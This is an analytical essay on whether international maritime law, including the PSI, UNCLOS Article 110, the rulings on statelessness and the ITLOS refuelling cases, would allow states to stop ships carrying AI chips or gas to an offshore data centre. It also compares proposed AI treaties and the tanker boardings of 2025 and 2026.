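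The American boarding agreements with Liberia and the Marshall Islands fill the gap by defining related materials as materials, equipment and technology of any type that are connected with weapons of mass destruction and destined for use in developing, producing, using or delivering those weapons. The boarding state therefore needs to know something about the buyer as well as the cargo.

Security Council Resolution 1540 of April 2004 has a broader definition with two requirements. The goods must be covered by relevant multilateral treaties or arrangements, or appear on national control lists. They must also be goods that "could be used" for the design, development, production or use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery, whether or not anyone intends that use. The resolution does not specify whose national list counts, so on a broad reading, a listing in one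 country's export controls could meet the first requirement for every country.

The 2005 SUA Protocol is the narrowest. Article 3bis makes it an offence to transport equipment, materials, software or related technology that "significantly contributes" to the design, manufacture or delivery of such a weapon, if the person transporting it intends it for that purpose. A neighbouring clause on nuclear material requires only knowledge of the intended use. Transport means initiating, arranging or controlling the movement, so a deckhand commits no offence just by working aboard. A government can ask to board without proving the intention, but it must have reasonable grounds to suspect the intention as well as the cargo.

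### Chips, turbines and gas

The case for treating AI chips as weapons-related is strongest under Resolution 1540. The US export control list includes the example platform's GPUs and racks, which satisfies the first part of the definition. They could also help to design weapons, and American officials have acted on that concern before. In 1998 IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling computers without a licence to Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and paid an $8.5 million fine. In 2015 the Commerce Department blocked Intel processors for Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the fastest in the world, because it believed such machines were being used for nuclear weapons work.

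Another argument for treating the chips as weapons-related concerns the models they would train. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that governments began to regulate the most advanced AI largely out of fear that it would help malicious actors make cyber-weapons and even biological weapons. On this argument, a chip that trains such a model contributes indirectly to weapons design.

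However, the same GPUs can run models that write software or answer customers' questions, and most of them do. The US government controls their export chiefly on grounds of regional stability, although it also mentioned weapons of mass destruction when it introduced the controls in 2022. The GPUs are also not the obvious choice for designing nuclear weapons. Nuclear simulations have traditionally used 64-bit arithmetic, while Nvidia designed the GB300's GPUs for numbers of 8 bits or fewer and gave them much less 64-bit capacity than the older H100. They would still be useful to a weapons laboratory that used AI models to approximate its simulations.

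The lack of intent is a bigger obstacle to treating AI chips as weapons-related cargo. An operator that sells computing to anyone who pays does not intend to design weapons, even if it suspects that a customer might misuse a model. Under the SUA Protocol and the American agreements, the chips would count only if the buyer was doing weapons work. Racks bound for a North Korean missile institute would probably qualify, whether they were going to a barge it leased or to a site on land.

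The chips probably fall within Resolution 1540, but the resolution does not authorise anyone to board ships. It requires states to keep export controls on related materials, and its main aim is to keep weapons from non-state actors, which it defines as people or entities acting without the lawful authority of any state. An operator licensed by the platform's flag state could argue that this definition does not cover it.

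Some gas turbines are on a control list too. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, lists efficient marine gas turbines of about 24 megawatts or more that can burn liquid fuel. The entry includes industrial turbines adapted to generate a ship's electricity. A gigawatt platform could easily use turbines of that size, and its operator would choose ones that take liquid fuel if it wanted to switch to oil when gas ran short. Whether the entry applied might depend on whether the platform was a ship or an installation. But these turbines are listed because they drive warships. One bound for a commercial data centre would almost certainly not count as weapons-related, though one bound for a secret uranium enrichment plant might.

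Natural gas meets none of the tests for weapons-related cargo. No weapons-related control list includes it, and it is an ordinary fuel whoever burns it. The SUA Protocol does make it an offence to discharge LNG from a ship in a dangerous quantity to intimidate a population or coerce a government. That offence would cover a terrorist who used the cargo as a weapon, but not a carrier delivering it to a customer.

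| Cargo | American boarding agreements | Resolution 1540 | SUA Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and racks | only if destined for weapons work | probably yes | only if the sender or carrier intends weapons work |
| Gas turbines | only if destined for weapons work | doubtful, even for listed models | almost certainly no |
| Natural gas | no | no | no |

### Pedrozo's argument about oil money

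One argument for bringing fuel within the PSI is based on the money it earns. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a campaign of "maximum pressure" on Iran, and later that month the State Department sanctioned 16 companies and ships involved in Iran's oil and petrochemical trade. Washington then announced that it would use the PSI to stop Iranian oil tankers. In his Lieber Institute article, Pedrozo, who teaches at the US Naval War College, accepts that people will question whether the PSI covers tankers. He argues that Iran spends its oil revenue directly on weapons of mass destruction, missiles and military support for groups such as the Houthis in Yemen, so the revenue qualifies as "related materials".

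The argument has some support in a 2010 Security Council resolution on Iran, whose preamble noted a potential connection between the country's energy revenue and the funding of its nuclear programme. Pedrozo also limits his claim by insisting that any boarding must comply with national and international law, which in most cases means getting the flag state's consent. If he is right, the United States could invoke its boarding agreements against tankers flagged in the states that signed them, and could ask other participants to keep their promises.

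However, a tanker carries oil, and the revenue moves through banks. The American agreements cover only goods destined for use in weapons programmes, and Iranian oil is destined for a refinery. The argument also has no obvious limit. Iran earns foreign currency from pistachios and carpets too, and if a government spends any of its income on missiles, all of its exports could be described as missile-related. Pedrozo may have used the word "directly" to prevent this, but a warship's crew cannot trace how a government spends its money.

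Pedrozo's argument gives odd results for the example platform, because the money from a gas delivery goes to the seller. A carrier bringing Iranian gas would be a target whatever the platform did with its computers, while the argument would not apply to a carrier bringing Nigerian gas, even if the platform was designing weapons. The platform's own revenue comes from computing, which it sells over a satellite link rather than shipping.

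A government could adapt Pedrozo's argument. If money that pays for weapons is related to them, then fuel for the computers that design them should be too, and its connection to the weapons is closer. The government would still need evidence of weapons work on the platform. The argument would also cover heating oil for every laboratory with a part in a weapons programme, which is probably more than PSI participants thought they had agreed to. When the Security Council restricted fuel for North Korea in 2017, it named refined petroleum and set an annual limit rather than relying on the phrase "related materials".

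### What an agreement on AI would have to define

An agreement written for AI could cover data centres without treating them as weapons plants. To support interdiction at sea, it would have to define the cargo it covers and the activity it prohibits, obtain flag states' consent in advance, and include a rule for states that did not join.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts of a new agreement. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would start with the United States and China, which would each hold a veto. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

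The draft agreement defines the cargo precisely enough for a boarding officer to use. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. One of the example platform's racks is far above that limit. A single tray has four GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, for a total of 1,152 gigabytes, just below the memory limit of 1,280. Two trays in the same hold would exceed it. Members would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval, so carrying even one tray on the small supply vessel without that paperwork would break the rules.

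*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes a simpler rule that would work well on a ship. Chips of data-centre quality would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and governments would report where their chips are to an international body. An officer could check the racks' numbers against the register, and a ship taking the racks to an unlisted barge would be in breach before it arrived.

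Any such definition would go out of date. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. To give the same protection, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, leave open which chips governments would need to monitor and whether ordinary gaming processors might become relevant. A flag state that had agreed to searches for racks weighing more than a tonne might not want to allow searches for gaming computers.

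The draft does not mention fuel, so it would be less useful to a government that wants to stop fuel shipments. Its definition of AI hardware includes power supplies and cooling equipment, but this seems to mean server-room equipment rather than turbines. Its limits on sales cover only chips and the machines that make them. Members could still impose trade sanctions on a platform, and these might cover its gas.

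The prohibited activity is also clear, but it can't be seen from a ship. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in under three hours. The example platform's 485,000 GPUs would take about 35 minutes, even if each were no faster than an H100. Stopping the chips would be far more effective than turning back a gas carrier due in three weeks, which might prevent later banned runs but could not prevent the first.

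The draft therefore also makes it a breach to keep a cluster outside a declared and monitored site. A mid-ocean platform would have trouble qualifying as such a site. Access might mean, for instance, that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The example platform is more than 200 nautical miles from any coast, a trip of more than 10.5 hours for a ship at 19 knots.

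### What the proposals provide for ships and non-members

The treaty drafted by Scher and his colleagues has no rules on ships, flag states or boarding. The nearest provision is an article on "protective actions", which include "interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters". A member could take such action as a last resort if it had credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It would also have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping. Other members would promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

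If Panama were a member, its promise not to retaliate might amount to consent to the seizure of chips on a Panamanian ship. A registry's lawyers could reasonably argue that the promise does not authorise a boarding. The draft does not settle who may board, how long the registry has to answer, or who keeps the chips and prosecutes the smugglers, all of which the PSI agreements cover.

A stronger form of advance consent already exists for fishing. Under the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, a member of a regional fisheries body may board and inspect any other state party's fishing vessels in the high seas areas the body covers, without asking the flag state each time. This works partly because the same conservation rules apply to the inspectors and the fishing fleets. A similar clause for AI chips would let a navy inspect a cargo ship without waiting for the flag state's permission, provided that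 state had joined the agreement.

The draft is firmer on non-members. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states that had not joined, or to "entities outside a Party State". That phrase would cover a company on an unregistered barge without anyone having to decide which country the barge was in. Protective actions could also target non-members, including any state that had left after the required year's notice.

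A treaty cannot bind a state that has not agreed to it, so a member that seized racks from a non-member's ship could not cite the treaty as its authority. For action against non-members' ships, the paper relies instead on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which it interprets as allowing action before an attack. Many governments and international lawyers reject such a wide reading.

Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant. This would avoid confrontations at sea by stopping the chips before they were shipped. Belfield models the agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members may not export nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. He argues that governments would refuse to supply an insecure "compute haven", by analogy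 with a tax haven, because it would undercut their own rules. An offshore platform could easily fit that description, though he is writing about states.

The agreement would need active support from only a few places, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Exporters, rather than navies, would be mainly responsible for enforcing it. Six large companies would start a register of chips, and auditors would check it. If chips went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible, so shipping companies would have good reason to check where the chips were going. Belfield concedes that countries without access might find the system as unfair as some find the nuclear one, and that it would encourage smuggling. He did not think smuggling was large at the time, but he was writing in 2024, before some of the biggest cases came to light.

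Unlike a data centre on land, one at sea may have no importing state, so members would have to decide whether a barge's eligibility depended on its registration, its operator's nationality or something else. The simplest solution would be to treat every unregistered platform as non-compliant.

Some have also suggested banning data centres in submarines, which could hide from inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly proposes keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, because inspections there could expose secrets. A naval submarine is among the most sensitive of such sites. Its engines might produce 30 megawatts, enough to power very roughly 20,000 H100s, which is more than a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty. But a ban would do little for interdiction, because it would restrict where computers may operate,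 not what ships may carry, and naval submarines, like other warships, are immune from boarding on the high seas.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s in data centres fixed to the seabed. They found that power and cooling were manageable, but that constant repairs to the network would be a severe obstacle. They thought a state would be more likely to hide the chips underground or in a disguised factory. A seabed data centre needs no fuel ships, because its electricity comes by cable from shore. It does need ships to lay the cable, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the right kind. An agreement could require the operators of those ships to report their work, which would be much easier than searching freighters for chips.

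| Proposal | Covered goods | Treatment of non-members | Rules for ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | AI chips and chip-making machines | sales normally refused; seizure of clusters as a last resort | no boarding or flag-state rules |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | large quantities of advanced chips | no exports until found compliant | relies on exporters, a register and audits |
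| Ban on data centres in submarines | none; restricts the location | would not bind them | no basis for boarding |

### How long consent takes to build

The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking shows what flag states will agree to when they have few doubts about the cargo. Under Article 17, a state that suspects another member's ship of smuggling drugs may ask the flag state to confirm the registration and authorise a boarding. Each member must name an authority to handle these requests and must answer them quickly, but may refuse them. The convention came into force in November 1990, less than two years after its adoption. It had more than a hundred parties by the mid-1990s and has about 190 now.

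That speed came after decades of preparation. The first international drug treaty dates from 1912, and by 1988 most states had accepted common lists of banned drugs and criminalised the trade. Article 17 still left the details to further agreements. European states signed one in 1995 that aims for an answer to a boarding request within four hours, and it took five years to come into force. The United States has made about forty agreements with individual countries. Although these governments all regarded cocaine smuggling as a crime, they still wanted to decide case by case who could board their ships.

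The SUA Protocol has grown much more slowly. It has about fifty parties some twenty years after its adoption, an average gain of two or three a year. At that rate it would need about another 25 years to match the PSI's 115 participants. One reason is probably that it covers dual-use equipment, which legitimate companies sell every day, whereas no legitimate export industry depends on heroin. Joining also requires governments to create new crimes in national law for a kind of shipment that many of them have never seen.

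AI chips have more in common with the goods covered by the SUA Protocol than with drugs. The chips are legal and valuable, and no treaty bans what the platform would do with them. A broad agreement with boarding rights could well take more than a decade. A major incident might shorten this, as the *Achille Lauro* hijacking led to the original SUA Convention in under three years, but that convention had no boarding procedure until the 2005 protocol.

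Bilateral agreements would be quicker. The United States signed its first three boarding agreements within fifteen months of announcing the PSI. It could now propose adding AI chips bound for unregistered or undeclared sites to the goods those agreements cover, without changing the rest of the text. This would help against the cargo ship carrying the racks if its flag state accepted the change. Registries would have more reason to resist a clause on natural gas, because LNG carriers are expensive and their owners can easily move them to another flag.

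## Stopping a supply ship without its flag state's consent

If a registry refuses a boarding request or does not answer it, a navy's main remaining power on the high seas is the right of visit in Article 110 of UNCLOS. A government that cannot use this power would have to argue that some general rule of international law excuses overriding the flag state. Navies have often relied on the right of visit since late 2025, boarding more than twenty tankers suspected of evading sanctions, so there is recent practice to compare with the article's text.

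### What Article 110 covers

Article 110 forbids a warship from boarding a foreign merchant ship on the high seas unless a treaty allows it or there are reasonable grounds to suspect one of five things. The same rule applies in EEZs. Coastguard ships and government aircraft may also exercise this right to board if they are clearly marked.

| Ground for suspicion | What the boarding state may do if it is right | Could it cover a ship supplying the example platform? |
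|---|---|---|
| Piracy | Seize the ship and try the pirates | No |
| Slave trade | Free the slaves; prosecution falls mainly to the flag state | Only if the ship carried slaves |
| Unauthorised broadcasting | Arrest and prosecute, if it has one of the listed links to the broadcast | No |
| Same nationality as the warship | Apply its own law | Only if the warship's own country had registered the ship |
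| No nationality | Disputed | Yes, if the ship had lost or faked its flag |

The 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which UNCLOS largely replaced, did not contain the broadcasting ground. Negotiators added it to the list in the 1982 text after the pirate radio stations of the 1960s, together with the ground for stateless ships. The broadcasting ground covers radio and television programmes that a ship or installation sends to the general public in breach of international regulations. A data centre that serves paying customers by satellite does not fit this description. The ground also applies only to the broadcasting ship, so it would not have allowed a navy to board a pirate station's supply boats.

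Article 110's list of exceptions does not include sanctions evasion, as Just Security's *Five “Blockades” and One Legal Problem* points out in a critique of American operations against Iran. It also omits drug smuggling and carrying missile parts, which is why governments negotiated the consent procedures for both. Supplying a data centre is not on the list either, and a court is unlikely to add it by analogy, because these are exceptions to a rule that states regard as fundamental.

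The warship may first send an officer to check the supply ship's documents and verify its right to fly its flag. The officer may examine the ship further only if suspicion remains. If the suspicion was unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the warship's government must pay for any loss.

### How a ship becomes stateless

Statelessness is the only ground likely to apply to an ordinary supply ship. Stateless ships usually claim a flag they have no right to fly, because no state has registered them or because a registry has struck them off. The International Maritime Organization has identified 587 ships under false flags, according to gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026).

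A flag also gives no protection if other states do not recognise the country it stands for. In 1946 a British warship stopped the *Asya*, which was carrying Jewish immigrants towards Palestine and raised first a Turkish flag and then a Zionist one. The Privy Council, then the highest court for British-ruled territories, held in 1948 that the ship was stateless. A supply vessel flying the flag of a self-declared platform state, such as the one Del Complex advertised, would also be stateless.

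Under Article 92, a ship that sails under the flags of two or more states and switches between them for convenience may not claim any of those nationalities, and other states may treat it as stateless. The rule predates electronic tracking. Tankers now often fly one state's flag while broadcasting another nationality over the automatic identification system (AIS), a transponder system that reports a ship's identity and position. Just Security's *Was the Visit and Seizure of the Skipper* argues that this counts as using two flags, and the National Maritime Foundation's *‘Statelessness’ and Maritime Law Enforcement in International Law* (2026), an Indian legal analysis, agrees. The argument is sensible but seems to be untested in an international court.

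According to Pedrozo's Lieber Institute article, the United States treats a ship as stateless if it shows no name or flag, if the master does not claim a nationality when asked, or if the state he names denies the claim or cannot confirm it. Under the last condition, a properly registered ship could be treated as stateless because its registry keeps poor records or cannot be reached at the weekend.

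Poor supervision by the flag state does not make a ship stateless. UNCLOS requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but ITLOS has twice held that other states may not disregard a flag because they think the link is weak. In the *Saiga* case, the tribunal also treated a tanker as a Vincentian ship even though its provisional registration in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had expired more than six weeks before Guinea arrested it.

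A government can, however, cause a ship to lose its flag. The tanker *Midas* was flying the Panamanian flag when the US Treasury sanctioned it in May 2026 for carrying Iranian oil. By July it had become the *Midag*, and a shipping database listed its claimed Zimbabwean flag as false. In November an EU naval force boarded it in the Mediterranean, as The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) reports. Within six months of the sanctions, any navy could board the ship, though no court had ruled on its conduct.

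### Whether a navy may seize a stateless ship

UNCLOS sets out what a state may do after boarding a ship for piracy, slavery or unauthorised broadcasting, but not after boarding one for statelessness. Governments agree that they may board a ship suspected of being stateless and check its papers, but they disagree about whether they may then seize it.

In the American view, every state has jurisdiction over a stateless ship, so the United States may treat one as if it were American. Just Security's *Maritime Law Enforcement on the High Seas*, by a US Coast Guard officer writing in a personal capacity, quotes a 1982 appeal court decision that calls such ships "international pariahs". American courts have applied this view for decades to boats carrying drugs. The main argument for it is that if no state could act, a crew could put their ship beyond all law by throwing away its papers.

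Other governments hold that statelessness only removes the flag state's objection, and that the boarding state still needs its own reason to act, such as its nationals owning the ship or working on it. Some lawyers would limit the boarding state further, to matters such as seaworthiness. They argue that UNCLOS explicitly allows states to arrest pirates and unauthorised broadcasters, and that its drafters probably did not intend their silence on stateless ships to grant similar powers. Losing a registration is also not a crime in the way piracy is.

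The Coast Guard officer concludes that both positions remain legally supportable because states are divided. This suits governments that want to seize ships, but it reflects how rarely anyone can challenge a seizure. A stateless ship has no flag state to bring a case. *US Ship Seizure in the Caribbean* (Mu, 2026), written from a Chinese perspective, notes that the crew members' governments can still protect them. However, those governments have little incentive to sue over the ship.

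### The boardings of 2025 and 2026

| Ship and date | Boarded by | Flag | Authority claimed or implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boracay*, September 2025 | France | Benin, which the crew could not prove | check of nationality | sailed on; captain later convicted |
| Cargo ship from China to Iran, November 2025 | United States | not made public | not made public | cargo taken, ship released |
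| *Skipper*, December 2025 | United States | Guyana, which denied it | statelessness and a US court warrant | ship and oil held for forfeiture |
| *Centuries*, December 2025 | United States | Panama, which had not withdrawn it | "false flag" | seized |
| *Marinera*, January 2026 | United States, with British help | Russia, newly acquired | statelessness and a US court warrant | seized |
| *Tifani*, April 2026 | United States | Botswana, doubtful | statelessness, sanctions and wartime powers | ship and oil held for forfeiture |
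| *Jin Hui*, May 2026 | Sweden | Syria, which denied it | false documents | detained; captain arrested |
| *Smyrtos*, June 2026 | United Kingdom | Cameroon, which had struck it off | right of visit | seized |
| *Midag*, November 2026 | EU force | Zimbabwe, false | right of visit | released |
| *Soufia 1*, December 2026 | EU force | none valid | right of visit | released |

The *Skipper* was the first of seven tankers that the United States seized in the Caribbean and North Atlantic in about six weeks, as part of its campaign against Venezuela. Mu notes that at least two of the seven were empty, so the government wanted the ships as well as the oil. In February 2026 the Justice Department asked a court to forfeit the *Skipper* and about 1.8 million barrels of crude. The complaint alleges that the ship earned money for Iran's Revolutionary Guards (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Seeks Forfeiture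 for Tanker and Oil Cargo Seized off Venezuela*, 2026). American law allows the government to confiscate the assets of people who support terrorism, wherever they are held.

Critics mostly accept that the United States could lawfully board the *Skipper*, because Guyana had denied registering it, but they object to the seizure and forfeiture that followed. TRT World Research Centre's *Stretching the Law of the Sea* calls these an overreach that turns a power of inspection into domestic criminal jurisdiction. The Just Security article on the *Skipper* is more cautious, and one of its two writers favours broad powers over stateless ships. It still expects the use of American sanctions to remain contentious, because the Security Council had not authorised them.

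Other cases in the series were weaker. Panama said that the *Centuries* had broken its maritime rules but did not revoke its registration, so the ship appears to have had a flag state. The *Marinera* was named the *Bella 1* and flying a false Guyanese flag when it first fled the US Coast Guard in December. During the chase it took its new name and a temporary Russian registration, and Russia asked Washington to stop the pursuit. American forces boarded it south of Iceland on 7 January.

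A ship may not change its flag during a voyage without a real transfer of ownership or change of registry. The United States dismissed the Russian flag as a ploy. McLaughlin (2026), in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding*, finds this hard to defend, because states have wide freedom to decide which ships they register and Russia had confirmed that it registered this one. The two-flag rule would have helped the United States only if the ship had still been on another state's register, which nobody claimed. CNA's *The Shadow Fleet's New Flags Challenge Order at Sea* (2026) describes a vigorous debate among specialists and suggests that an international court may have to settle it. On the public facts, Russia has the better argument, although Britain's help suggests that American and British government lawyers either disagreed or had information that is not public.

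The *Tifani* is harder to classify because the United States has given several reasons for boarding it. American commandos boarded the tanker in the Bay of Bengal on 21 April 2026, during the blockade of Iran. Days earlier, US Central Command had claimed a wartime right to search any ship under Treasury sanctions, anywhere in the world. The Pentagon nevertheless used a peacetime term, "right-of-visit boarding", for the similar boarding of the *Majestic X*, according to Gorrivan (2026), in *US Seeks Forfeiture of Seized Oil Tankers Linked to Iran*. In *U.S. Boardings Neutralize Iranian Regime’s Shadow Fleet*, Tua (2026), a US Army officer, defends the operations on the basis of statelessness and reports that federal agents served warrants for both tankers and their cargo, worth nearly $600 million. Ma (2026), in *The U.S. may soon receive $600 million worth of Iranian oil*, describes the legal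 route as prize law, the old law on capturing ships in war.

*Five “Blockades”* rejects the claim that a Treasury listing creates a right to board, since no manual on naval warfare recognises such a right. According to the paper, the *Tifani* was probably stateless, which would have justified a visit regardless of sanctions. The boarding would therefore be a poor precedent for boarding a sanctioned ship with a genuine flag.

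The boarding most similar to the example platform's chip shipment is the least documented. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed officials, that American special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in November, several hundred miles off Sri Lanka. The ship was sailing from China to Iran with components that had both civilian and military uses, apparently for conventional weapons. The team seized the cargo, which the officials said it later destroyed, and let the ship go. The ship's flag is not publicly known, so nobody outside government can say whether the flag state consented, whether the ship was stateless, or whether the United States acted without either basis. The boarding is therefore evidence that a navy is able to seize dual-use goods at sea, but very little evidence that doing so is lawful.

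European governments have used the same powers more cautiously. Spanish troops boarded the *Soufia 1* from a helicopter and small boats while it was sailing empty about 70 nautical miles off Oman. They photographed its papers, confirmed that it had no flag and left. According to gCaptain, the mission said the information might support new sanctions or action by officials at the ship's destination. The EU's Mediterranean force has made six such checks since May 2026. Lawyers told The Insider that a government that kept a ship would face questions about the legal grounds, the cost, and what to do with the crew and cargo.

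The tougher European cases happened near the boarding state's own coast, where its prosecutors could rely on offences in national law. Sweden arrested the *Jin Hui*'s captain over false documents, and France convicted the *Boracay*'s captain of refusing to comply with orders. A short detention achieves little on its own. Estonia detained the *Boracay* in April 2025, when it was called the *Kiwala* and flew a false Djiboutian flag, and France boarded the same ship five months later.

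Tanker owners have adapted by using a flag that is hard to dispute. In *Implications of Reflagging of Shadow Tankers to Russia*, Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock (2026) write that the number of Russian-flagged tankers has risen considerably and that the problem of invalid flags has largely disappeared. The claim about invalid flags looks too strong, given what EU forces found in November and December. But their main point is sound. Once a ship has a valid flag, coastal states lose their best argument for boarding it. *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, makes the same point.

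### Three rulings on refuelling at sea

The tankers in these cases were carrying oil to market. ITLOS has decided three cases about ships that delivered fuel to customers at sea, which is closer to how the example platform would be resupplied.

In its 1999 *Saiga* ruling, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that Guinea could apply its customs laws in its EEZ only to installations. Guinean patrol boats had arrested the tanker in October 1997, beyond the southern edge of the zone, a day after it sold diesel to three fishing boats. Guinea unloaded nearly 5,000 tonnes of diesel, and a court fined the master about 15 billion Guinean francs for smuggling. The tribunal found that the pursuit was unlawful and that the officers had used excessive force, and it awarded the ship's flag state, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, about $2.1 million. Both governments had asked the judges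 to decide whether refuelling ships in an EEZ is a freedom of the seas, but the judges declined because they could settle the case without deciding that question.

In the *Virginia G* case of 2014, Guinea-Bissau had arrested a Panamanian tanker for refuelling foreign fishing boats in its EEZ without a permit. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a coastal state may regulate such refuelling because it has the right to manage fish in the zone, and the fuel lets the boats keep fishing. It added that the state has no such power over other refuelling there unless UNCLOS provides one. The tribunal therefore found the boarding and arrest lawful, but it ruled against the confiscation of the ship and its fuel because the owners' failure to get a permit came partly from a misunderstanding and a lesser penalty would have been enough. Guinea-Bissau had to pay $388,506 for the fuel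 and about €146,000 for repairs to the ship.

The *Norstar* case concerned a Panamanian-flagged tanker that, from 1994, sold diesel to large yachts on the high seas off Italy, France and Spain. Italian prosecutors suspected the operators of tax fraud, alleging that they bought the fuel tax-free in Italy and sold it to yachts that carried it back. In August 1998 a prosecutor in Savona ordered the ship's seizure, and Spain carried out the order in September, when the *Norstar* was at Palma de Mallorca. An Italian court acquitted the accused in 2003, but the ship never sailed again and was scrapped in 2015.

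Panama argued that Italy had interfered with freedom of navigation. Italy replied that it had prosecuted offences committed on its own territory and that the arrest took place in a port, where the freedom does not apply. The tribunal found that the sales at sea were a central part of what the prosecutor had targeted, and held that refuelling other ships on the high seas is part of the freedom of navigation. It still had to decide whether a state can breach that freedom without physically interfering with a ship at sea.

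The tribunal held that a state can breach the freedom of navigation by arresting a ship in port for what it did on the high seas. The flag state's exclusive authority bars other states from boarding its ships on the high seas, and also from applying their criminal and customs laws to the ships' lawful activities there. If a government could prosecute the same conduct as soon as a ship came into port, the freedom would mean little, because every ship has to enter a port eventually. The place of arrest may matter in some cases, but it was not a defence for Italy.

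The vote was 15 to 7. The dissenting judges thought the majority had expanded freedom of navigation into a general limit on lawmaking, even though nobody had stopped the *Norstar* from sailing. Panama had asked for tens of millions of dollars and received $285,000 plus interest for the loss of the ship.

### From refuelling a ship to refuelling a platform

The example platform does not navigate. It uses the gas it receives to generate electricity for computers, and part of it is probably an installation rather than a ship. A government could argue that *Norstar* protects only fuel that helps a vessel sail, and so does not cover delivering 174,000 cubic metres of gas to a moored barge.

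This distinction probably does not help it much. The LNG carrier is itself navigating, whatever its customer does with the cargo, and the tribunal's broader point about the flag state's authority did not depend on what the yachts did with the diesel. The freedom to build installations on the high seas would also mean little if other states could freely punish anyone who supplied them. But the ruling protects only lawful activities, so a treaty banning such deliveries would weaken that protection between the states that joined.

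*Norstar* matters most for port measures. If the carrier unloaded at the platform and later called at Rotterdam, and Dutch prosecutors charged its foreign master with supplying an illegal data centre, the case would look very much like Italy's, and the carrier's flag state could sue. The Netherlands would do better to prosecute something that happened on Dutch territory, such as a false customs declaration or the shipping of controlled chips out of a Dutch port without a licence, and to make sure that the charge did not really concern the delivery. Refusing the carrier entry would also be safer than punishing its crew, since a port state decides who may use its ports, but no tribunal has tested a refusal of this kind against *Norstar*.

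A coastal state may be able to use the *Virginia G* reasoning against supply ships in its EEZ. It regulates economic installations there as it does fishing, and platforms need fuel just as fishing boats do, so it could argue that it may also regulate a gas carrier supplying an unlicensed data centre. Enforcement would be harder to justify, because UNCLOS expressly allows boarding and arrest to protect fish stocks but has no equally clear provision for enforcing rules on installations beyond their safety zones. The argument does not apply on the high seas, where no coastal state has this jurisdiction.

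ITLOS rulings bind only the parties to each case, and the United States, which has not joined UNCLOS, cannot easily be brought before the tribunal. Other governments would still cite *Norstar* against the United States. The ruling would help them less if the ship were stateless, because the right Panama enforced belongs to a flag state.

### Countermeasures and necessity

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop breaching international law. A government might try to justify boarding a supply ship as a countermeasure. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts such rules, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The other state must have broken an obligation, the response must target that state and be proportionate, and the injured state must normally ask the other state to stop first.

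The countermeasures argument fails for the example platform. No rule forbids supplying a data centre, so Liberia breaches no obligation when a Liberian gas carrier does so. The platform's flag state might break a commitment, such as one in a future AI treaty, but a countermeasure against that state would not excuse boarding a Liberian ship. The argument would be stronger if the ship and the platform flew the same flag.

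The other obstacle is that countermeasures must not involve force. In *Guyana v. Suriname*, Surinamese patrol boats had ordered a drilling rig out of a disputed area in June 2000 and warned that the consequences of staying would be its own responsibility. The tribunal held in 2007 that this was an unlawful threat of force, which Suriname could not justify as a countermeasure. Sending an armed team aboard a ship without consent would be harder to defend than a radio warning. Some lawyers regard small boardings as law enforcement rather than military force, but a tribunal as strict as the one in *Guyana v. Suriname* might disagree.

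A state may plead necessity even if no one else has breached an obligation. Breaking its own obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously harm the essential interests of others. The best-known example at sea is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-flagged tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. After attempts to salvage it failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and no government protested.

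Guinea raised necessity in the *Saiga* case, arguing that untaxed fuel sales cost it much-needed revenue. The tribunal accepted that such an interest might be essential but found no evidence of grave and imminent peril, and it was not convinced that extending customs law into the EEZ was the only way to protect that revenue. Most arguments for stopping a supply ship would face the same difficulties. A government could not easily claim that boarding was the only way to protect its interests if it had not yet asked the flag state, sanctioned the owners or gone to the Security Council.

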